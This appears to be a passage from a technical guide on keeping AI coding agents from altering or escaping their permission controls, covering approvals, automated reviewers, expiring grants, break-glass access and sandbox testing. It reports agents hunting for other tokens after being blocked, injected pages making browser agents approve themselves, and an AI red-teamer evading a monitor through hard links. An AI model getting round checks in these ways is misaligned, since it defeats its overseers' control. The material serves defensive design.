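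A remote service can look up its own current rule when a request arrives. For example, a code host that checks whether an account may merge does not rely on a policy file that the agent could roll back, or on permissions written into a token. The lookup fails if the service is unreachable, but then the agent cannot merge anything either.

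## Allowing exceptions without letting the agent approve itself

Even a well-protected policy sometimes blocks legitimate work, because nobody can predict everything a task will need. If there is no quick way to get an exception, many users turn the protection off. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated Codex users switch to full access or write very broad rules. Within OpenAI, a sizable minority let every command that begins with "python" run outside the sandbox. This is close to having no sandbox, since a Python program can do almost anything the user can. In Claude Code, 25% of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

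The target property allows exceptions as long as a party other than the agent authorises them. However, a person's approval is only an effective control if they understand the request.

### Approval fatigue

People who answer too many prompts stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this is weak evidence of fatigue by itself because most of the requests are probably harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, however, so they seem to read some requests more carefully than others.

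An experiment by Anthropic gives better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue cannot be the whole explanation, because most testers approved the command even early on. The testers weren't working on their own code, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic published the result to support making its automated reviewer the default.

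Another cause is that approval prompts often give too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents. In 80 of them, actions had gone ahead under automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt to run a set-up script looks routine but does not show the script's code.

A sandbox reduces permission prompts because the agent can work freely inside it. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut these prompts by 84% in its internal use, but did not report whether people read the remaining ones more carefully.

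Asking users to write their own rules in advance may not help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared this with asking users to approve each action. In an analysis of the first 94 participants, written policies blocked 25 percentage points less overreach (actions that went beyond what the user wanted). Participants with written policies also approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the other group. This second comparison is less reliable because the policies determined which actions participants were asked about.

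### From request to expiry

An exception should go through these steps:

1. The agent requests one exact action, including the tool, its arguments and the resource it would affect. The agent can give a reason, but the approver should treat it as an unverified claim.
2. A program outside the agent's control shows the approver the action itself, together with the user's original instructions and any earlier steps that affect its meaning.
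3. The approver grants one operation on one resource until a stated time.
4. The enforcement point records the request, the decision and every use of the grant in a log that the agent cannot edit.
5. When the time is up, the enforcement point refuses further use and closes any open connections, so nobody has to remember to remove the permission.

The second step matters because an action can look harmless on its own. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send only summary totals to an auditor. An injected instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

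They tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, who each judged six unsafe requests and six legitimate ones.

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
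| The same facts, with the combined effect stated and linked to its evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information clearly helped, but the benefit of reorganising it is uncertain. After adjustment, the difference between the last two prompts could be anything from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests and took twice as long to answer as they did with the short description. People will spend that long on a prompt only if they see few of them.

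The harness also has to run exactly what the approver saw. Otherwise, the agent could get approval for one recipient and then substitute another. In *The Agent Access Model*, a design by Silverlock published by Cloudflare, the enforcement point freezes the complete request, checks it and then executes that same copy.

Silverlock also limits what an approver can grant. Each task starts with a maximum set of permissions, and an approver can allow a risky action within that set but cannot expand it. Wider permissions require a newly authorised task, which is similar to restarting under a new policy. This limits the damage a deceived approver can do. The drawback is that someone has to predict the task's needs well enough to set a useful maximum.

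### Choosing the approver

| Approver | Advantage | Main weakness | Suitable requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Knows what the task is for | Wants the task finished and gets tired of prompts | Narrow, short exceptions |
| A second person | Has less stake in finishing the task | May be slow or approve as a favour | Actions that are hard to undo |
| An administrator | Knows the company's rules and other systems | Is further from the task, and usually slower | Lasting permissions and higher maximums |
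| An automated reviewer | Answers quickly and does not get tired | Can misjudge a request or be misled | Frequent, low-risk requests |

The approver must grant exceptions somewhere the agent cannot operate. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) describes how text planted in a web page can make browser agents authorise access not specified in the task. If an approval page opens in a browser that the agent controls, the agent can approve its own request, so the request should go to a separate device, as with the owner's override.

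The paper also reports tests of a server-side gate that compares each approval with the access the task calls for. The gate let through all 73 authorised runs and rejected all five in which the agent approved the wrong account. These results assume the gate already has a record of what the task authorises. Working this out from a request in ordinary language is much harder.

### What makes an automated reviewer independent

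In auto-review, a second agent answers Codex's requests instead of the user. Trębacz and colleagues report that sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often with auto-review. But the reviewer is also a model, so its independence has to come from its context, the material it reads and the limits on its power.

Giving the reviewer a fresh context seems to matter more than using a different model. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models more often failed to report a risky action when it appeared as their own previous turn than when it appeared in a new conversation. Merely telling a model that it had written the action did not cause the bias. The reviewer can therefore be the same model as the agent if it starts in a separate conversation, though the two may still share blind spots. Khullar and colleagues also warn that tests on fixed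 examples can make a self-monitoring model look more reliable than it will be in use.

Vendors disagree about what the reviewer should read. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex's reviewer sees the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, relevant tool calls and their outputs, and the exact request, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a stricter filter that keeps only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. This prevents the agent from arguing for its own request and stops instructions planted in a web page from reaching the reviewer directly.

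With Anthropic's filter, if the agent cancels a job that the user did not name, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up. But when Anthropic restored the agent's messages and the tool outputs to the reviewer's input, the reviewer did worse on a test of overeager actions. Anthropic's approach therefore seems the better starting point, at least for an agent that reads a lot of untrusted text.

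Both reviewers make mistakes. Codex's reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections in three categories. Anthropic's reviewer missed about nine of 52 real overeager actions (17%). The test sets differ too much to rank the two products. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. Asking the agent to clean up a pull request, for example, does not authorise it to overwrite the branch's history. A grant that names the operation and the resource leaves much less room for this error.

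Part of the 17% comes from a decision to interrupt people less. Anthropic's reviewer first applies a quick filter, then reconsiders whatever the filter flags in a second stage. The filter alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions but flagged 8.5% of ordinary ones. The second stage cut these false alarms to 0.4%, or from 850 to 40 per 10,000 ordinary actions. A company could skip the second stage for its most sensitive systems and send every flagged action to a person.

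An agent that can keep rewording a request will eventually find a version that works. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of getting past the reviewer, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Codex therefore interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or after ten within the last 50 reviews. The second limit is necessary because any result other than a denial resets the first count, so an agent could keep resetting it with harmless requests.

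The reviewer's instructions are a control too. Codex users can set them in a local configuration file, although an administrator's version takes precedence. If the agent could write to that file, it could tell its own reviewer what to approve, so the file belongs in the authority graph. There should also be some actions the reviewer cannot approve. Anthropic designed its reviewer never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

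Codex's override is a good example of a narrow exception. If the reviewer denies an action, the user can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer still checks the retry and can refuse again if its policy does not let users override that kind of denial.

Even a good reviewer can check only the requests that reach it. Trębacz and colleagues advise against relying on auto-review to stop a model that deliberately hides its aims, because such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox. Their own testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer.

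### Permissions that outlive the task

A good approval can still leave a dangerous permission behind. Santos-Grueiro uses the term "lingering authority" for a temporary permission that remains available after the part of the task that justified it ends. PORTICO, the monitor whose contract lists every permission an agent could receive, also revokes those permissions.

In one example, an agent has to add a timeout option to a program. It starts with access to one source file, its test file and the command that runs the tests. When the agent finds that it must also change a second source file, it asks for access. The contract lists that file, so PORTICO issues a handle, a reference that works only for this task, file and type of operation. When the tests pass, PORTICO cancels the handle, removes it from the options shown to the model and rejects any later attempt to use it.

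Only events that the monitor can trust can end a permission or justify a new one. For example, PORTICO runs the tests itself and ignores any message from the model claiming that they passed. If the agent faked a pass by deleting the failing tests, it would only lose its permission early. But it might keep a permission by leaving a test broken, so a designer should add a time limit.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same grants at the same moments but never cancelled them. Both completed all ten tasks in one test. Afterwards, PORTICO blocked all ten attempts to reuse an expired permission, and in a separate check it blocked all six forbidden writes through old handles. The other version allowed all sixteen. These results mostly confirm that the mechanism works as designed, and they do not measure how often agents misuse old permissions.

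Agents completed fewer tasks under the tighter control. On tasks that often needed extra access, agents under PORTICO finished 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 under a fixed list of allowed tools. Without any temporary grants, the success rate was 21%. In another 42 runs on real projects, agents finished 31 with PORTICO and all 42 when permissions lasted for the whole task. Some contracts had ended a permission too early, and some agents did not ask for a new one. Developers are more likely to notice an unfinished task than a leftover permission.

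### Handing on less than one holds

Agents often start other agents, which need permissions of their own. Attenuation means giving another agent a narrower permission than one's own. *CAPMAS* (2026) gives an example in which an agent limits its credential to a company's projects data before passing it to a manager agent. The manager further limits it to read-only access and passes it to a database agent.

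CAPMAS uses macaroons, which are credentials that any holder can add conditions to. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) explains that these conditions can only restrict what the credential allows. An agent can add them without contacting the service that issued the credential, so narrowing a permission is quick. The agent must pass on only the narrowed copy, because anyone who gets the original can use all of its powers.

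*AgentCap* (2026) sets out a similar rule for signed tokens. Let b be the number of calls a token permits, e its expiry time and d the number of further times holders can pass it on. A token derived from it must cover the same action and resource, with

b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d

The limit on calls applies to each derived token separately, so an agent with ten calls left could give ten to each of five helpers. To prevent this, the enforcement point should also count the helpers' calls against the original limit.

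Karp argues in *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* that banning delegation altogether makes systems less secure. Suppose someone is allowed to read and update a database and wants to run a query with a program they don't fully trust. If the system won't let them give the program read-only permission, they may give it their full credential instead. The program can then update the database, and its actions will appear in the log as the person's.

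Karp also objects to limits, such as AgentCap's, on how many times people can pass on a permission. A limit of three may work until a company adds a fourth step to its process. Karp would rather ask people to follow a delegation policy and give a reason when they break it, since most people want to obey. That is a weak safeguard against a prompt-injected agent, but Karp's main point still applies, because an agent that has no narrow permission to pass on may share its wide one instead. A designer can allow delegation and enforce the narrowing, so that passing on a permission never adds access.

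An injected instruction could also make the agent send a token to a stranger. Silverlock's design ties each token to a secret key that the harness holds and the model never receives, so the stranger could not use the token without the key.

### The same exception granted two ways

Suppose an agent is investigating a wrong total on an invoice page. At 2 p.m. it needs to read the invoices table in a test database, but the sandbox blocks the connection.

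In the first version, the harness prompts the developer for permission to run the agent's Python script outside the sandbox. The developer chooses "always allow", and the harness saves a rule that covers every Python command. The agent finds the error and finishes at 2:20.

In the second version, the agent asks to read that one table. The developer sees the request on a phone and at 2:03 approves read access for 15 minutes. A proxy outside the sandbox checks each query, adds the database password and forwards the query, so the agent never receives the password. At 2:18, the proxy closes the connection and refuses further queries. Anthropic uses a similar proxy for Git in its cloud version of Claude Code, which checks the branch and the repository before it attaches the real credential.

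At 9 a.m. the next day, the agent reads a web page that contains an injected instruction. The table shows what the attacker could reach through the agent.

| Resource | After "always allow" | After the 15-minute grant |
|---|---|---|
| The invoices table | Yes, if the script can find the password | No |
| Other tables in the database | Yes, if the password covers them | No |
| The developer's home folder | Yes | Only what the sandbox allows |
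| Other internet addresses | Yes | Only what the sandbox allows |
| Invoice data that the agent saved in the project | Yes | Yes |

The agent needed one table for a few minutes, but the first version gave it nearly all of the developer's access indefinitely. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes this as a general problem with "always allow" options, which reduce fatigue but silently widen what the user trusts. Claude Code's auto mode ignores such broad rules, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

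After access expires, the agent may still have invoice data in the conversation or in a file it copied the data into, so the last row is the same for both. The developer can reduce this risk by granting access to only the necessary columns and starting a new conversation afterwards.

A developer who needs the same table every day will find the second version tiresome. An administrator can solve this by reviewing the log and writing a lasting rule for that table. The harness should not create the rule automatically after a certain number of approvals. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and concluded that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference. Silverlock also warns that an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine.

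### Emergency access

Sometimes the normal approval process is too slow or is broken. For example, a payment system might fail at 3 a.m. while the approval service is down. Companies prepare for this with emergency access, often called "break-glass", which lets a few people bypass the usual approval.

In most emergencies, a person should use this access to fix the problem directly and leave the agent's policy unchanged. The agent can still help by reading logs or drafting a command for the person to check and run. If the agent has to act, the person can start a new session with a narrow, short-lived grant.

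The access should belong to a few named people on call, each with a separate account, so that the log shows who used it. A physical security key is a sensible safeguard because an agent cannot copy it from a disk. The accounts should not depend on the approval service, or an outage of that service could disable both. Requiring two people would be safer, but a second person may be hard to reach at 3 a.m. A reasonable compromise is to let one person act and alert another immediately.

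Emergency credentials must never be in the agent's environment, because agents that are blocked sometimes look for a way around the block. In one incident recorded by Anthropic, an agent got an authentication error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes a test in which a gate refused an agent's destructive request seven times. The agent reported that the gate had blocked every credential it tried, including an administrator's token from a backup file. But an emergency credential is designed to get past such a gate. Refusals occurred in only 5 of the test's 90 steps, but using an emergency credential successfully just once could be enough to remove the agent's limits.

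The agent's environment includes places people forget, such as backups, command histories and browsers that are still signed in. Someone who uses emergency access on the agent's machine may leave a working login behind, so they should use a different computer.

The next working day, someone who did not use the emergency access should review what happened. The reviewer compares the log with the stated reason, checks that every temporary change has ended and replaces any credential the agent might have seen. The log should come from the enforcement point and the affected services, because the agent's account may be mistaken or influenced by an attacker. OpenAI (2026) exports Codex's approval decisions, tool results and network blocks for this kind of investigation. The reviewer should also find out why the normal process failed. If people needed emergency access because no approver was awake,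 the company can add an approver in another time zone.

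## Testing whether the controls hold

The target property covers every sequence of actions the agent could take, which is too many to test, but a reviewer can test the facts the property depends on. The authority graph shows which routes to a control the designer believes are closed, and a short script can check whether they are closed on a real machine.

The test script should run under the agent's account, in a session started by the normal launcher, because running it in an administrator's terminal would test the administrator's permissions instead. A fixed script also works better than asking the agent to try something forbidden, because if the model declines, the reviewer still doesn't know whether the control works. The script and its results should be kept outside the project, where the agent cannot edit them.

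### Five checks on a deployment

The agent's account should not be able to change any policy source. For each source in the inventory, the script tries to edit the file, replace it, delete it, and create it if it is missing. Each operation is tested separately because an account may be able to replace a file that it cannot edit, as in Baldwin's Unix example. The script repeats the attempts through every tool that can write, such as the harness's file tool, the shell and any MCP server. Eight sources, four operations and three tools make 96 attempts, which take seconds. The reviewer then restarts the harness and checks the policy again, because some changes take effect only at the next start.

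Next, the reviewer uses a spare machine to test four faults in separate runs: a missing policy file, an unreadable policy file, a blocked settings server with no cached copy present, and a disabled sandbox dependency. The runs are separate because a product may stop when its sandbox is missing but carry on without its remote settings. The harness passes a run if it exits before the model can call a tool.

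A forbidden setting should have no effect, whichever source it comes from. The reviewer requests full access through each source in turn: the project file, the user's file, an environment variable, a command-line option and a tool-call argument. After each request, the script attempts an action that only full access would permit, because the settings screen may not match what the harness enforces. A second round should combine sources, because single-source tests would miss cases like Claude Code's, where one source can displace most of another.

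To test rollback protection, the reviewer gives the harness four policy files, each with only one fault so that a refusal shows which check worked. One file expired yesterday, one has a version number below the minimum, one is meant for another group of machines, and one has a single altered byte. A company that relies on file permissions instead of signatures can test whether the agent's account can restore an old policy from a backup.

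Finally, a blocked action should leave a record that the agent cannot alter. *Verification testing*, a guide to testing an agent's web filter, counts a block as successful only if the request fails and the traffic log has an entry for it with the destination and the policy's name. The script should then use the agent's account to try to edit and delete that entry.

The same guide pairs each blocked request with a request to an allowed destination, which must succeed. Without this second request, a machine with a broken network connection would pass every blocking test. The other checks need a similar pair. For example, a test that a script cannot write to the policy folder also needs to confirm that the script can write to a permitted folder. Otherwise, a script that cannot write anywhere would pass even if the policy folder had no special protection.

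### Looking from inside the boundary

An agent can finish its work normally without a sandbox, because a sandbox blocks only actions outside its limits and an ordinary task may never attempt one. GitLab always lets its sandboxed flows (its name for agent jobs) contact the company's GitLab server and write to the working directory. A flow that edits code and reports back to GitLab therefore behaves the same way with or without the sandbox.

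GitLab recommends testing the sandbox with a flow that prints evidence of whether the sandbox is working. The flow has to attempt actions that would turn out differently without the sandbox. The table lists the results to expect under GitLab's documented rules.

| Attempt from inside the flow | Sandbox active | No sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Write to the working directory | Works | Works |
| Contact the company's GitLab server | Works | Works |
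| Read a dummy file in the folder for SSH keys | Refused | Works |
| Write outside the working directory and `/tmp` | Refused | Works if the account has permission |
| Contact a working domain that no list allows | Refused | Works if the job's machine can reach it |

Only the last three rows distinguish the two cases. The dummy file matters because a fresh container may have no SSH folder, and a "not found" error could be mistaken for a refusal.

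The test also has to run after the sandbox applies. According to GitLab, a project's setup script runs before then and can read every variable in the flow's environment, including the access token of the user who triggered it. A test in that script would show no restrictions even if the sandbox worked.

The reviewer should read the test program's raw output, since the agent's summary could be wrong. Even raw output is weak evidence when a project supplies its own container image, because the image determines which programs the test uses. If the reviewer controls the server at the unlisted domain, they can also check its log, which shows whether the request arrived and which the flow cannot change.

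Job logs are useful but easy to misread. According to an older version of GitLab's documentation, a job logs that it has found the sandbox package, SRT, and created a configuration before it tests whether the sandbox can start. If the test fails, the warning begins "SRT found but can't create sandbox". A search for "SRT found" would therefore match both protected and unprotected jobs.

Every test in a set can also pass while an important control is off. *Verification checks*, the documentation for a developer's own sandbox, lists 18 tests to run inside it. All 18 give the same results whether the sandbox's network restrictions are on or off, and the documentation lists a network test as a possible later addition. The tests also differ in how strong their evidence is. One reads the kernel's `no_new_privs` bit, which is good evidence because the kernel reports it. Another looks for an environment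 variable that marks the sandbox, which is weaker evidence because any program that starts the test could set it.

Status commands such as `claude doctor` are a quick first step and often show why a test failed. But they report the policy that the harness has read, so they would not reveal a bug in enforcement. For example, when VS Code's file guard failed to cover newly created files, its setting could still have looked correct.

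Data may still be able to leave even if a test shows that the controls block an unlisted domain. GitLab points out that an agent that takes over a permitted service can use that service's own connections, so every domain on the allowlist needs a reason to be there.

### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose a reviewer runs 300 independent trials and the control never fails. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

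(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

After 300 trials with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. If the true rate were any higher, 300 trials without a failure would happen less than one time in 20. For other large numbers of trials, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials, so showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 trials with no failures.

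The trials have to be independent and resemble the cases the reviewer cares about. Attempting the same forbidden write 300 times is closer to one trial than to 300, because a file permission normally produces the same result each time.

An attacker breaks the second condition by choosing the case. Suppose a sandbox blocks all but one of 10,000 possible actions, and the reviewer picks 300 at random, with repeats allowed. The chance of missing the gap is

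0.9999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.97

The reviewer will probably see no failures and correctly conclude that the failure rate for random actions is below 1%. But this is an average over the reviewer's cases, and an attacker who knows about the gap can choose a case that fails and get through every time. The missing settings file in Claude Code's Linux sandbox was a gap of this kind, because ordinary work would rarely create a file with that name in that folder.

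Structural checks, such as whether the agent's account can write to a folder, should therefore come first, because their results don't depend on what text the model has read or how an attacker phrased it. One attempt to write to the folder is enough for that folder, tool and account until somebody changes the setup. Repeated trials are better suited to things that vary, such as how often an automated reviewer misses a dangerous request or how often a session starts without its remote settings.

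### What a proof adds

A mathematical proof can cover every case, including the one an attacker would choose, but only within a model of the system. Two research systems from 2026, Tether and Agenra, use Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs. The table compares them.

| | Tether | Agenra |
|---|---|---|
| Verified component | The monitor that applies the policy | The core that checks each tool call |
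| Proved | Seven safety rules hold for one 24-rule policy, over action sequences of any length | Certified policy changes keep every declared workflow, usage limits hold, and arguments come from the declared operations |
| Assumed | The kernel, tracing, temporary file layer, network proxy and translation into actions work correctly, and the agent cannot alter the monitor or its rules | The Python layer works correctly, tools do only what they declare, calls run one at a time, and the agent cannot alter the monitor |
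| Measured cost | 4.7% of harmless runs blocked. Tracing slowed the experiments, with no published timing | 1.27–3.04 ms per workflow of three to five calls, against 0.76–1.52 ms in plain Python. Registering a task takes 22 ms, and checking a policy change about 0.1 seconds |

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that may upload status reports but never the company's server inventory. The agent uploads a harmless report, copies the inventory over it, and then uploads the file again with the same command. A monitor that checks each command separately cannot tell the two uploads apart. Tether labels the inventory as sensitive and passes the label on to any file that receives a copy, so it blocks the second upload.

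Tether runs each command in a temporary layer over the file system, records the command's system calls and holds its network requests at a proxy. It translates this activity into 11 kinds of action, such as reading, copying and uploading. The monitor checks these against the policy, and Tether then either keeps the changes or discards them.

One of the seven proved rules is that the monitor refuses every action that would modify a protected system path, apart from listed exemptions. If a company put its policy files on the protected list, this proof would be a much stronger version of the first of the five checks, because it covers every sequence of actions in the model. But the proof assumes that the agent cannot alter the monitor or its rules, which is part of what the reviewer wants to establish, so the evidence for that has to come from the structural checks.

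Sistla and colleagues asked an AI agent to get past Tether on ten tasks, and it succeeded in 40% of its attacks on the first version. The tracing had missed some routes, including hard links, which give one file a second name. After fixes, the rate fell to zero by the third version. A proof about the monitor could not have found these bugs, because they were in the part that translates system calls into actions.

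In recorded runs from two benchmarks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). A version of Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 91.6% of the same attacks and 9.7% of the harmless runs. When given Tether's policy, the reviewer blocked fewer harmless runs (3.5%) but also fewer attacks (89.2%).

By the earlier formula, 344 clean trials would give an upper bound of about 0.9%, but that is too optimistic here. The attacks are not independent, since 199 of them pursue only four goals. The count also excludes attacks that Tether cannot model, and Sistla and colleagues refined the policy using runs from the benchmarks. 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require a judgement about content. For example, an agent that writes malicious code into a file it is allowed to edit breaks none of Tether's rules.

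A policy change can also have unintended effects. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) gives an example with two permissions. The first allows one deletion of object B, and the second allows one deletion of object A. The monitor counts each call against the first matching permission that still has capacity. An administrator then widens the first permission to cover either object. An agent that deletes A now uses up the first permission and can no longer delete B, although it could before the change. It can also now delete A twice.

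Agenra checks whether a change would break existing work in this way. If Adm(P) is the set of call sequences that policy P admits, a certificate for changing P to P′ means that, for the declared calls,

Adm(P) ⊆ Adm(P′)

To rule out loosening, a reviewer needs to check the opposite inclusion, that the new policy allows nothing the old one refused. In one of Shivakumar and colleagues' tests, raising the limit on sending a report from one to two received a certificate, even though it let the agent send the report twice. Running the check with the two policies swapped should help, because no valid certificate could exist for this change in that direction.

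Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 policy changes to test the method. It certified all 21 that kept the existing workflows and none of the 30 that broke one. Where no certificate applies, Agenra can search every sequence of events up to a set length, but the search time rises quickly with length. Searching the report-sending task took 0.8 seconds for six events and 154 seconds for eight.

The assumptions about tools are easy to break. When a batch tool's declaration omitted some of its effects, the monitor allowed an undeclared deletion. The model can also differ from the application. Shivakumar and colleagues certified a real change to Dyad, an open-source app builder, that raised a free-message limit from five to ten. Dyad's code refunds a message that fails, but their model does not, so the result covers only successful messages. Someone therefore has to compare the declarations with what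 the tools actually do, and do so again when the tools change.

### Keeping the result current

A test result applies only to the harness version and configuration tested. The reviewer should rerun the suite on every harness release before the company installs it widely, and again after changes to the operating system, the policy, the tools or the container image. A change to a project's configuration file can matter as much as a new release. GitLab's *security considerations* warns that changes to its agent configuration file affect people other than the user who commits them.

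The policy an administrator wrote can also differ from the one in force. In the beta of GitLab's tool rules, an administrator can set a tool to "Always Deny", which hides it from the agent. GitLab enforces the rule for flows in a code editor's extension but not for flows on its CI/CD runners. The settings page could show the correct rule while the same flow has different limits in the two places, so the test suite has to run everywhere the agent does.

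To find such drift, the company can store the expected result of each test and compare it with the actual one. The change log helps narrow down the cause. GitLab records an audit event when someone creates or updates a tool rule. If a test result changes without such an event, the reviewer should look elsewhere for the cause, such as a new release or a failed download.

A company should treat a silent fallback, in which the agent carries on without a control, as a security incident even if no harm is visible. The company stops the affected sessions, lists every session since the last passing test, reviews what those sessions changed, and replaces any credentials they could have reached. At 2,000 sessions a day, a weekly test could leave 14,000 sessions to review. A few quick tests at the start of each session, before the model reads anything untrusted, or GitLab's option to fail jobs that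 have no sandbox would have stopped the first affected session.

### What OWASP and NIST ask for

The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which the software-security foundation OWASP published in December 2025, includes identity and privilege abuse, unexpected code execution and rogue agents. An agent that edits its own policy could involve all three risks. The list is voluntary and suggests mitigations, so a product cannot formally pass or fail it. A reviewer can use it to look for missing tests, but a claim to follow it is not evidence that any particular control works.

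The US standards agency NIST sets more specific requirements in SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, which federal agencies have to draw on. Control CM-5 restricts who can change a system, which corresponds to the check on policy sources. AU-9 requires protecting audit records from unauthorised modification and deletion. Under an enhancement to SC-7, the failure of a boundary device must not leave the system insecure, which is close to requiring a sandbox to fail closed.

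NIST's work on agents builds on this catalogue. In August 2025, NIST proposed versions of the controls for AI systems, including single agents and groups of agents. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for information about securing agents. Neither document imposed new requirements, so for now the general controls are the firmer basis for an acceptance test.

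### An acceptance checklist

Each question should have a yes-or-no answer, and someone other than the agent should collect the evidence for it. If the answer to either of the first two questions is "no", the deployment should stop, because the agent may be able to undo any controls that the other answers confirm.

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Does every route from the agent to a control need another party's authorisation? | A current authority graph and the result of its search |
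| Does the system refuse the agent's attempts to edit, replace, delete or create each policy source? | Script output for every source and tool, with the policy checked again after a restart |
| Does the harness stop when its policy or sandbox is missing? | A separate run for each fault, with no tool calls in the log |
| Does the harness reject a forbidden setting from every source? | A failed attempt at the forbidden action for each source and for risky combinations |
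| Does the harness refuse expired, older, altered and misdirected policies? | Refusals of files with one fault each, or failed attempts to restore an old file where the company does not sign policy |
| Are the limits active in a session that the normal launcher started? | Paired tests from inside the boundary and a matching log from outside it |
| Does every blocked action leave a record that the agent cannot change? | The log entry and the agent account's failed attempts to edit and delete it |
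| Does each exception need an approver outside the agent's control, and does it expire? | The record of a test exception and a refused attempt to use it after expiry |
| Has the suite passed on the installed version everywhere the agent runs? | Dated results with the version numbers of the harness, policy and container image |
| Does a silent fallback alert someone who treats it as an incident? | The record of a drill in which the reviewer deliberately disabled a control |
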